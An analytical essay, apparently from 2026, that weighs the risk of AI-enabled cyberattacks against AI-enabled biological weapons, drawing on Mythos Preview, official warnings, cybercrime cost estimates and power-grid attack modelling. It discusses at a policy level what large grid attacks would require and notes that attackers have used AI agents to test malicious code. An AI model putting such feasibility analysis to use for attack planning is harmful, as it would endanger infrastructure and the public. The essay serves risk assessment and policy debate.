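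The best evidence of malicious use and the best evidence of dangerous ability concern different models. The attackers whom the NCSC described used cheap models against familiar weaknesses, while Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws and Anthropic kept it away from the public. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. But experts had seen a surge in the flaws that software makers were finding and fixing without yet seeing a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

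### How quickly the capability could spread

How near the danger is depends on how soon attackers get models as capable as Mythos Preview. Rival developers were close behind. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies, and by May GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the earlier trend in the AISI's figures. But a company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse to serve attackers and watch for misuse.

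An open-weight model offers no such control. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, an essay for the national security publication Lawfare, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out that governments may have no way to undo the release of such a model. Attackers could also steal the weights of a closed model. Participants in the 2025 Washington discussion worried about this because many AI companies still protected their systems much as a university or start-up would.

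None of these routes has a known date. The NCSC's account shows that by autumn 2026 open models were good enough to help attackers exploit known weaknesses at scale. The sooner an open model can also do what Mythos Preview did in April, the less time defenders will have had to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

### Who has warned of what

On June 22, 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years," according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were describing how fast capabilities are changing, not predicting when a catastrophe will occur.

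On August 27, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other signatories warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" in which to strengthen cyber defenses. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* counted more than 100 signatories and mentioned hospitals among the likely targets. In November, the head of Britain's cyber agency said AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were likely by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

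In early December, three American bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The NSA nonetheless urged an immediate move to newer encryption, warning that adversaries were already collecting data that they hoped to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A weakness in a common encryption method is more fundamental than a flaw in one program because it endangers everyone who relies on that method, not only one program's users. Finding such weaknesses is one way AI could lead to a cyber catastrophe larger than any past attack.

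Three days later Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence agency MI6, told a conference in Doha to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead." Her unranked list of "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks," also reported in Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), includes chemical, biological and autonomous weapons alongside attacks on critical infrastructure and on cryptography.

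Few of these speakers compared cyberattacks with biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in June. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had shown the risks to cybersecurity to be "very real" and that biological risks "may soon follow." In a footnote he added that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse. He is probably the most prominent person to have said so plainly that the cyber risk comes first, but he gives no support to the idea that biological weapons now matter less.

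David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, dismisses most fears about AI as the hypotheticals of "doomers," according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. But they note that even he called the cyber risks of Mythos "more on the real side." The concession carries some weight because he had no wish to make it. His remark implies that the cyber danger is more credible than most others people have raised, but does not indicate how severe it is.

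Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves treat Mythos as a comparatively easy case. A software company may need only a few weeks with the model to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, while vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer to prepare. The warnings support the claim that cyberattacks come first well, but none of these speakers ranked cyberattacks above biological weapons in severity.

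### The reaction in Washington

Mythos had an immediate effect on American policy, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. In April, companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials began discussing restrictions. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. People aligned with Silicon Valley pushed back, and in early June the White House issued an executive order that set up only a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

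Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The immediate cause of the Mythos ban was a vulnerability that Anthropic said many publicly available models shared.

The danger from AI-enabled hacking cannot have risen and fallen as fast as the rules changed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that poor relations between Anthropic and the government played a part. The episode is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that officials were focused on cyberattacks and had no settled way of judging how dangerous a model was.

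### Whether developers gain from the alarm

Many of the strongest warnings come from companies that sell AI. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power, and can then sell access to the people it has frightened. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends to the model and $125 per million it produces. Skeptics also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which they regard as similarly capable.

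Amodei argues that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He rejects the view, popular in the industry, that public worry is a marketing problem. His argument answers colleagues who want a more cheerful message, but it does little to rebut the charge of exaggeration, since an executive who profited from alarm could say the same.

A better reply is evidence that others can check. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed real flaws. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the written details, so that anyone could later confirm that the company had those details in April. Governments also wanted their own check. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the dispute, explains that the AISI set out to establish whether Mythos Preview was a real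 advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The AISI, which sells no models, found a clear improvement over earlier models.

These checks resolve much of the dispute about what Mythos Preview could do in a test, but they cannot show how soon attackers will have an equally capable model or how much damage they would then do. The public still relies heavily on forecasts of both from companies that have a commercial interest.

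## The case that biological weapons remain the greater danger

Most people who rank biological weapons above cyberattacks accept that dangerous cyber capability arrived first. They consider biological weapons the greater danger because a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, far more than any recorded cyberattack has. They also expect AI to become as useful to someone making a biological weapon as it already is to hackers, perhaps within a few years. Governments could prepare in the meantime, but people who hold this view fear that they will focus on software security instead.

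The evidence is strongest for the claim about severity, thinner for the claim that little time remains, and weakest for the claim that attention to cyberattacks causes the neglect of biology.

### How Amodei compares the two

In January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about," because a biological attack could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against.

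He pointed out that AI-led cyberattacks, unlike biological ones, had already happened, and he expected them to become an unprecedented threat to computer systems. He nevertheless gave them only one paragraph, because he thought they were much less likely to kill people, "certainly not at the scale of biological attacks," and because he saw some hope that defenders could keep up with attackers with enough investment. He was less hopeful about biological defense, since a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise notes that health systems often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

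Mythos did not change his ranking, which he defended on similar grounds in his June essay.

According to Amodei, releasing a plague takes roughly the skills of a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, and such people usually have careers to lose and no desire to commit mass murder. Those who want to commit it usually lack the skill and discipline. There have been exceptions. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefense researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent. Amodei fears that AI could supply the missing skill by coaching an ordinary person for weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer.

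He thinks the same reasoning applies to other fields, including hacking. But in hacking, AI adds to the many criminals who already have both the motive and the skill to attack computers, whereas in biology it could create capable attackers where there are almost none today.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that the worst biological attack could be worse than history suggests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that engineers have made materials stronger than any in nature, and that AI might similarly help even a state such as Russia build something worse than any natural disease. The comparison with materials does not show how hard it would be to make such a pathogen.

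Amodei describes a still more extreme possibility, "mirror life," meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to break them down, and in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth. Creating them with AI's help would take models far more capable than those of early 2026. According to a 2024 scientific report, mirror bacteria could plausibly be created in one to a few decades. Mirror life therefore adds to the tail risk from biology but does not make a biological catastrophe nearer.

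### What industry leaders say in private and in public

Many of Amodei's peers seem to share his ranking. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The column appeared three months after Mythos put hacking at the top of Washington's agenda.

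The answers are good evidence of what these leaders fear, but the question leads them to name the worst outcome they can imagine, however unlikely. Axios called the outcome plausible but wrote, "This isn't a likely scenario." It did not say how many leaders it had asked or identify those who gave the answer. It also cited the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which does not separate biological weapons from cyberattacks and so cannot confirm the ranking.

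On June 4, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. Executives of synthetic DNA companies also signed. According to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), two think tanks organized the letter, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

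Under the proposal, those companies and the makers of synthesis machines would have to screen orders. Suppliers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that slipped through. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, but that may not be enough. In an MIT study cited by Amodei, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Even compulsory screening would have limits. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that checking orders against lists of known threats will probably fail, over time, to catch agents that AI has designed.

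The letter is weaker evidence for ranking biology above cyber than its signatures suggest. Its text, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), never mentions cyberattacks. It calls the evidence about present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That wording helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign it. Twelve weeks later, leaders of most of the same companies signed the August open letter on cyber defense. They evidently thought both dangers were urgent, and neither letter ranks them.

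### The head of MI5

In his annual speech on October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave the clearest ranking of the two threats by a public official. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported his acknowledgment that nobody had yet used AI this way. He also said that AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, a remark that got wide coverage. McCallum therefore treated biological weapons as the more severe threat, although he saw cyberattacks as more immediate.

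His reasoning resembles Amodei's. He worried that AI might make "comparatively low sophistication actors" more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around it. Reuters reported that MI5 had already caught would-be attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods, though these cases did not involve biology.

MI5 sells no AI models, which makes McCallum a useful check on the companies. He also has expert advice. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) describes a new AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5 that draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. But he published no evidence for his ranking, and his agency's work may have influenced it, since counterterrorism is one of MI5's main jobs and another agency, the NCSC, leads on cyber defense. MI6's chief, by contrast, stressed cyber disruption in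 her December speech, as the Associated Press reported, and did not rank the two dangers.

### SecureBio's "Bio Mythos" argument

SecureBio, an American biosecurity research organization, accepts that AI became dangerous in cybersecurity first. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it uses “Bio Mythos” to mean a future model that crosses into dangerous biological ability as Mythos did in cybersecurity. SecureBio fears that nobody will recognize such a model in time.

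SecureBio expects governments to handle AI-enabled biological threats worse than they have handled AI-enabled cyberattacks, because pathogens can reproduce and attackers have the advantage in biology. It describes the response to cyber threats as improvised. Cybersecurity experts had warned for years that models were passing the milestones that would make them useful in real attacks, yet Mythos still surprised policymakers, and defenders got a head start only because one company chose to give them one. After Anthropic released Fable to the public, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide.

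Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to detect in biology than in cybersecurity, because a model helps with only part of the work of making a weapon and testers cannot safely let anyone do the rest.

SecureBio doubts that there will be a single threshold to watch. It expects each new model to help somewhat more with several parts of making a weapon, so policymakers could misjudge both when dangerous ability will appear and what should count as dangerous. The overlap with medicine makes this harder, because a step toward a weapon may look like ordinary research. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

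SecureBio offers its Bio Capabilities Index as evidence that models are approaching this point. The index is a single score that combines a model's results on several tests, ranging from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions, so a score can fall even as ability grows.

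SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to offer legal protection to developers who submit their models and fix what testers find. SecureBio also wants standard tests, so that scores are comparable across models, and a rule that only verified users get advanced biological capabilities by default. It leaves open who should have the authority to declare a model too dangerous.

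This argument's weakness is that it fits almost any observation. If a dangerous model could arrive unrecognized, a year in which nobody recognizes one does not count against the theory, but it is also what we would see if no such model existed. The index cannot settle whether one exists, because it measures performance on tests done at a computer. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. SecureBio's chart of cyber and biological scores rising together may show only that models are improving at tests in general. SecureBio also has a stake in the answer, since it develops the kind of measurements it wants governments to require.

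Events give some support to the claim about poor visibility. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the company's lower biological threshold, but the government's dispute with the company that month was about hacking. A developer can evidently place a model over a biological threshold without much public notice. Whether a model at that level makes a catastrophe likely is a separate question, and trials in which people do real laboratory work provide far better evidence on it than an index does.

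### Panjabi's triggers for action

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes signs that would show the danger moving closer. He models them on his team's response in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately, and Panjabi recalls telling him to wait. His team had agreed in advance that sustained spread from person to person would trigger action, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

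Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attack. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but he thinks nothing followed because there was no rule set beforehand for what should happen. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI companies signed in October, still largely leaves companies to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on.

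Panjabi would watch for three developments, and he pairs each with a safeguard. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to overcome experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgment, which he pairs with independent testing of models before release. The second is an order to a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory for a dangerous sequence that AI generated, which he pairs with tools to mark and trace such designs. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work demands, which he pairs with wider screening where digital designs become physical substances. A model merely answering a dangerous question would not be enough to trigger a response. By his account, AI has "not yet dissolved" the physical barriers.

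Under the bird flu rule in 2023, the trigger would have led the government to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments. Under this plan, governments would have to adopt independent testing and tracing before any trigger, because these are largely ways of finding out whether one has occurred. People could also disagree about what counts as "substantially". Even so, Panjabi's version offers a test that SecureBio's doesn't, because it describes events that people could look for. If good monitoring kept finding none, the case for a near biological danger would weaken.

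### Whether attention to cyberattacks is wasting time

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build layered defenses against AI-enabled biological weapons. Nobody who considers these weapons the greater danger has shown how much time is left. Amodei writes "may soon follow" without giving a date, and SecureBio reports a rising trend but gives no date either.

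There is better evidence that the American government has neglected biodefense. By the end of the Biden administration, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. Under President Trump, that team shrank, and at times nobody there worked solely on the subject, former officials told The Washington Post in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* recommends hiring more staff and putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefense. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on synthesis screening early in 2026, but Panjabi found in October that the Senate's bipartisan screening bill had stalled.

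Cyberattacks do not explain this neglect well, because the staff losses began after Trump returned to office in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos. Alarm about hacking might even help biodefense, since independent testing and vetted access would help protect against both dangers. SecureBio uses the shock of Mythos to argue for preparing for biological threats.

### Private fear and the missing attack

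Critics object that executives' fears are not evidence. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the industry talks of threats to humanity to build excitement before a stock market listing, or to distract from less flattering issues such as its wealth and power. She guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. Scientists are also less united than the executives. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

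Some people who hold this view accept expense or regulation because of it, and others gain nothing from it. Amodei says the filters that block dangerous biological answers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. The DNA companies that signed the June letter were asking for rules that would bind them, and McCallum has no product to sell. These examples fairly answer the charge of insincerity. But sincere people can be mistaken, and most AI executives have no special knowledge of how hard it is to make a weapon.

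The other common objection is that people have predicted AI-enabled biological attacks since 2023 and none has occurred. In August 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* described how the biochemist Rocco Casagrande had brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing to show what a chatbot had taught him. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to harm and for properly controlled tests. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of past terrorist attacks, according to a medical journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins, but EconoTimes points out that the company did not claim those users intended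 harm.

Amodei replies that skeptics keep falling back on new objections as models improve. In 2023, they said that Google already offered everything a model could. Later they said that models gave only theoretical knowledge and could not help anyone acquire a weapon. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the risk that builds up across millions of people over a few years.

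The lack of an attack so far is weak evidence for either side. Three years would pass without a major attack 97% of the time if the chance of one were 1% a year, and about half the time even if it were 20%. Developers also did not think their models were close to giving dangerous help until 2025, so the earlier years hardly test the warning.

Amodei thinks the best objection, though he has rarely heard it, is that the people AI would help most may not want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He considers this "very flimsy protection," because organized terrorists do plan patiently and a single attacker would be enough. The historical record cannot show how much protection a lack of motive gives. Biological attacks may have been rare because few people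 wanted to carry them out or because few were able to, and AI would remove only the second obstacle.

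## The case that harm from cyberattacks is bounded and recoverable

Skeptics accept that AI will make cyberattacks more common but doubt that many will be catastrophic. The costliest cyberattacks on record did about as much damage as a bad hurricane. Breaking machinery through a computer network is hard, victims can usually restore what they lose, and the states most capable of a crippling attack have reason to fear the response.

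This case is strong if a catastrophe means hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a million deaths, but weak if the threshold is SB 53's $1 billion. It also relies on a record of past attacks that mostly predates attackers' use of capable AI.

### What past attacks have cost

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher who used to run a database of insured disaster losses, makes the most detailed historical argument. In *Lights Out* (2025), he reports that no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and that the last one of that size was in 2004. By his count, the cyber events since 1998 that affected a large population and cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation, add up to about $326 billion, or about $12 billion a year. Hurricane Ida alone cost $27 billion to $40 billion in 2021. More than 90% of the cyber losses came between 1998 and 2008. Johansmeyer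 credits better security for the decline, so he isn't arguing for weaker defenses.

The older figures may be too high. Halstead and Righetti examined published estimates for past worms and found many unreliable. They think WannaCry and NotPetya, at roughly $1 billion and $10 billion, were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. If so, the worst attack on record did even less damage than Johansmeyer thinks, but his evidence that security has improved since 2008 is also weaker.

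Attacks on single companies usually cost less. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million to $19 million. The 2017 breach at the credit firm Equifax cost far more, with up to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. That exceeds SB 53's monetary threshold, but few people would consider the theft comparable to an epidemic.

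One objection is that past losses occurred when few people had the skill to attack well. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign in February. The attacker relied on stolen credentials and targeted devices with weak passwords and no second login check. AI increased the attacker's reach, but there is no sign in this case that it helped the attacker breach well-defended targets.

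*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. Those who doubt that cyberattacks would be catastrophic can accept this too, since a society can live with a great deal of disruption.

### The yearly cost of cybercrime

Many small attacks might still add up to a very large loss. To judge how much AI could add, we need to know what cybercrime costs now, and published estimates range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a March 2026 GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, compares 27 estimates and then presents its own.

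People who argue that the harm is bounded put little trust in the highest figures. A 2018 model from the research organization RAND estimated losses as high as $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world output. It assumed that every business in an industry would lose the same share of revenue as the victims in a database of unusually costly incidents. Another RAND model counted all assets, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack. Such models show roughly how much there is to lose, which is very different from the losses attackers cause.

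GovAI's own estimate has three parts:

- **Businesses, about $200 billion.** In a British government survey of 2,180 firms, 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% reported a harmful outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $726 per business. The researchers tripled that to allow for other incidents, multiplied it by Britain's 1.4 million employers, and scaled the result up to include the public sector and then the world.
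- **Individuals, about $200 billion.** The researchers scaled up a survey of about 10,000 American adults.
- **Defense, about $100 billion.** The world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and the researchers assumed that half of it goes on prevention.

The estimated total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The tripling is a guess, as the researchers acknowledge, and fewer than 80 large firms supplied cost data. The estimate also leaves out lost business, stolen intellectual property, harm to national security and deaths.

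The table shows how much cybercrime would have to rise to add a given amount of damage each year. The middle column contains GovAI's figures, and the outer columns use the same arithmetic with the low and high ends of GovAI's range.

| Added damage per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
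| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

AI could produce a 2% rise by making scams and break-ins slightly more efficient, with no new kind of attack. It may have done so already. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that existing data could not reveal such a change, because the uncertainty in the total is hundreds of billions of dollars. They add that AI might also reduce losses by helping defenders.

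Whether a gradual rise in harm could be a catastrophe depends on the definition. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, and most developers' safety frameworks also focus on single events. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues objected that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. If annual damage counts, cyberattacks cause a catastrophe every year and did so before AI, which makes the term much less useful for comparing them with biological weapons.

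### What a $100 billion blackout would take

James Lewis of CSIS wrote in 2020 that "it is easier to imagine a catastrophe than to produce it" (quoted in Johansmeyer). People most often imagine an attack on the power grid, because so much else depends on it.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attacker would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is nearly 17 billion person-hours without power, about 10,000 times as many as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. In the most serious of those attacks, Russia cut power to 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 for between one and six hours, or at most 1.4 million person-hours.

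GovAI's estimate implies a loss of about $140 per person per day, which fits the best historical comparison, the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. That blackout, which was not caused by hacking, affected about 50 million people for at least 29 hours. It cost less than $10 billion, or no more than about $165 per person per day.

GovAI considered two ways of causing the larger blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI found no single technical step that AI would need to make easier. The main constraint is operational, because the attacker has to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

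Even a much smaller attack takes a large organization. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a risk model in which a state cuts power to about a million American customers and causes billions of dollars in losses. The paper assigns this attack to a tier of operation that Halstead and Righetti describe as roughly 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million and state backing.

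As the grid changes, attackers may gain less from each break-in but find more ways to break in. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries spread across the country could multiply the targets an attacker would have to disrupt. But McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, who sees "a growing surface of attack" as the grid expands to power AI.

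AI may also weaken the constraint that GovAI identified, because teams of AI agents could take over the work of coordinating many tasks. The GAO describes attackers who used several agents in June 2026 to look for new techniques and test malicious code against security products. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, warns that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a "new superweapon" and cause harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

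GovAI argues that an AI capable of helping low-skilled people cause $100 billion in damage by attacking the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. It therefore considers this scenario a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed only to prevent such an attack. It finds attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and suggests that they may be more useful thresholds.

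### How quickly victims recover

Johansmeyer's main explanation for the modest record is "reversibility," or how easily and quickly victims can undo an attack's damage. Malware, unlike a missile, usually leaves a power station's equipment intact, so engineers can reinstall software, restore data from backups and turn the power back on. At an industry event in 2025, he said the "big one" insurers fear isn't coming "because cyber war doesn't work," Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine reported.

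Russia has used both hacking and bombing against Ukraine's power grid. In April 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut power to about two million people and failed. That November, Russian bombing left 4.5 million without electricity.

The failed attack also shows how attackers might get around the problem, because the hackers had added malware designed to slow the restoration of service. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former officials and other experts described their worst fears, which included an attack that also disables backup systems. The Washington Free Beacon's opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for several days during the Iran war. That would be much longer than the Ukrainian outage of 2015, but the plant was apparently minor and the attack did little damage.

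The American Academy of Actuaries modeled six extreme cyber scenarios and found that losses could vary tenfold depending on what it assumed about recovery and disruption. For example, an attack that cost $10 billion in a country that had practiced rebuilding could cost $100 billion in one that had not. An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues similarly called large attacks by AI agents "likely recoverable if we prepare." Governments and companies have to pay for that preparation in advance, and past recoveries don't guarantee future ones.

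### Why states hold back

The countries best able to attack a power grid also have a great deal to lose from retaliation. Chinese government hackers have already got into systems that run American infrastructure, but Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios that the United States would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace." GovAI thinks fear of retaliation strongly limits states' willingness to launch an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, except in an active conflict. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so it is unclear how making it easier for them would affect the risk.

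Fear of retaliation also limits the size of an attack. The state in the risk model above wants to do billions of dollars of damage and shake public confidence without making retaliation certain. This deterrence still allows many attacks that pass SB 53's threshold.

The threat of retaliation would also do little once a war had begun. Skeptics reply that a state at war has better weapons than cyberattacks, as Russia's bombing of Ukraine's grid suggests. That argument is weaker for a country that can't reach its enemy with bombs. The threat of retaliation can't prevent accidents either. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state might lose control of an AI agent it had placed in food or water systems and cause an unintended outage. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

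### Shared software and insurers' worst cases

Another reason past losses may be a poor guide is that many organizations now depend on the same few products. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, stopped bank transactions and made hospitals cancel surgeries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the damage from this accident at more than $5 billion. An attacker who gained control of such an update could choose when to release it and try to make the damage hard to repair.

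Insurers worry about this because their business depends on losses happening at different times. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious loss in a given year, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the firms all rely on one provider that fails about once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer gets no claims in most years and 1,000 at once when the provider fails. An article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that insurers should revisit their catastrophe models after Mythos, especially where many customers share a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure.

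Others in finance share the concern. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) argues that AI is eroding the assumption that losses are bounded and relatively infrequent. *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes cyber risk as a significant threat to financial and economic stability. CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk, called Mythos a good reason to review its assumptions about volatility, though it profits when insurers are worried.

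Some insurance executives disagree, including Jim Williamson, the chief executive of Everest. He said in June that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI" and accused the media of exaggerating the Mythos story, according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026). His company would lose money if he were badly wrong, which gives his view some weight, but he also has an interest in reassuring investors.

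In 2015, before any of these models existed, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described the most famous worst-case scenario, an attack on the American grid that left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., without power. They estimated the cost at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Fortune (2015) reported that insurers could lose more than $71 billion and that Lloyd's set the likelihood at 1 in 200. In 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system causes $3.5 trillion in losses.

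Johansmeyer finds these numbers hard to believe because the 2015 scenario affects less than twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but costs at least 24 times as much. His comparison leaves out how long the power stays off. At the daily cost implied by GovAI's estimate, 93 million people would have to lose power for about 18 days to reach $243 billion in losses, and for about 75 days to reach $1 trillion. The lower loss is extreme but conceivable if attackers destroy equipment, while the higher one requires either a disaster with no precedent in a rich country or daily costs that rise steeply as the outage goes on.

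The absence of such an attack since 2015 is consistent with Lloyd's estimate. If the chance were 1 in 200 each year, the probability of eleven years without one would be about 95%.

### Deaths from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have killed very few people. Johansmeyer, citing a 2024 study, calls the number of deaths "minimal." The true number is probably higher than any count, because deaths that follow a canceled operation or a delayed ambulance are recorded as deaths from illness. Still, an attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss.

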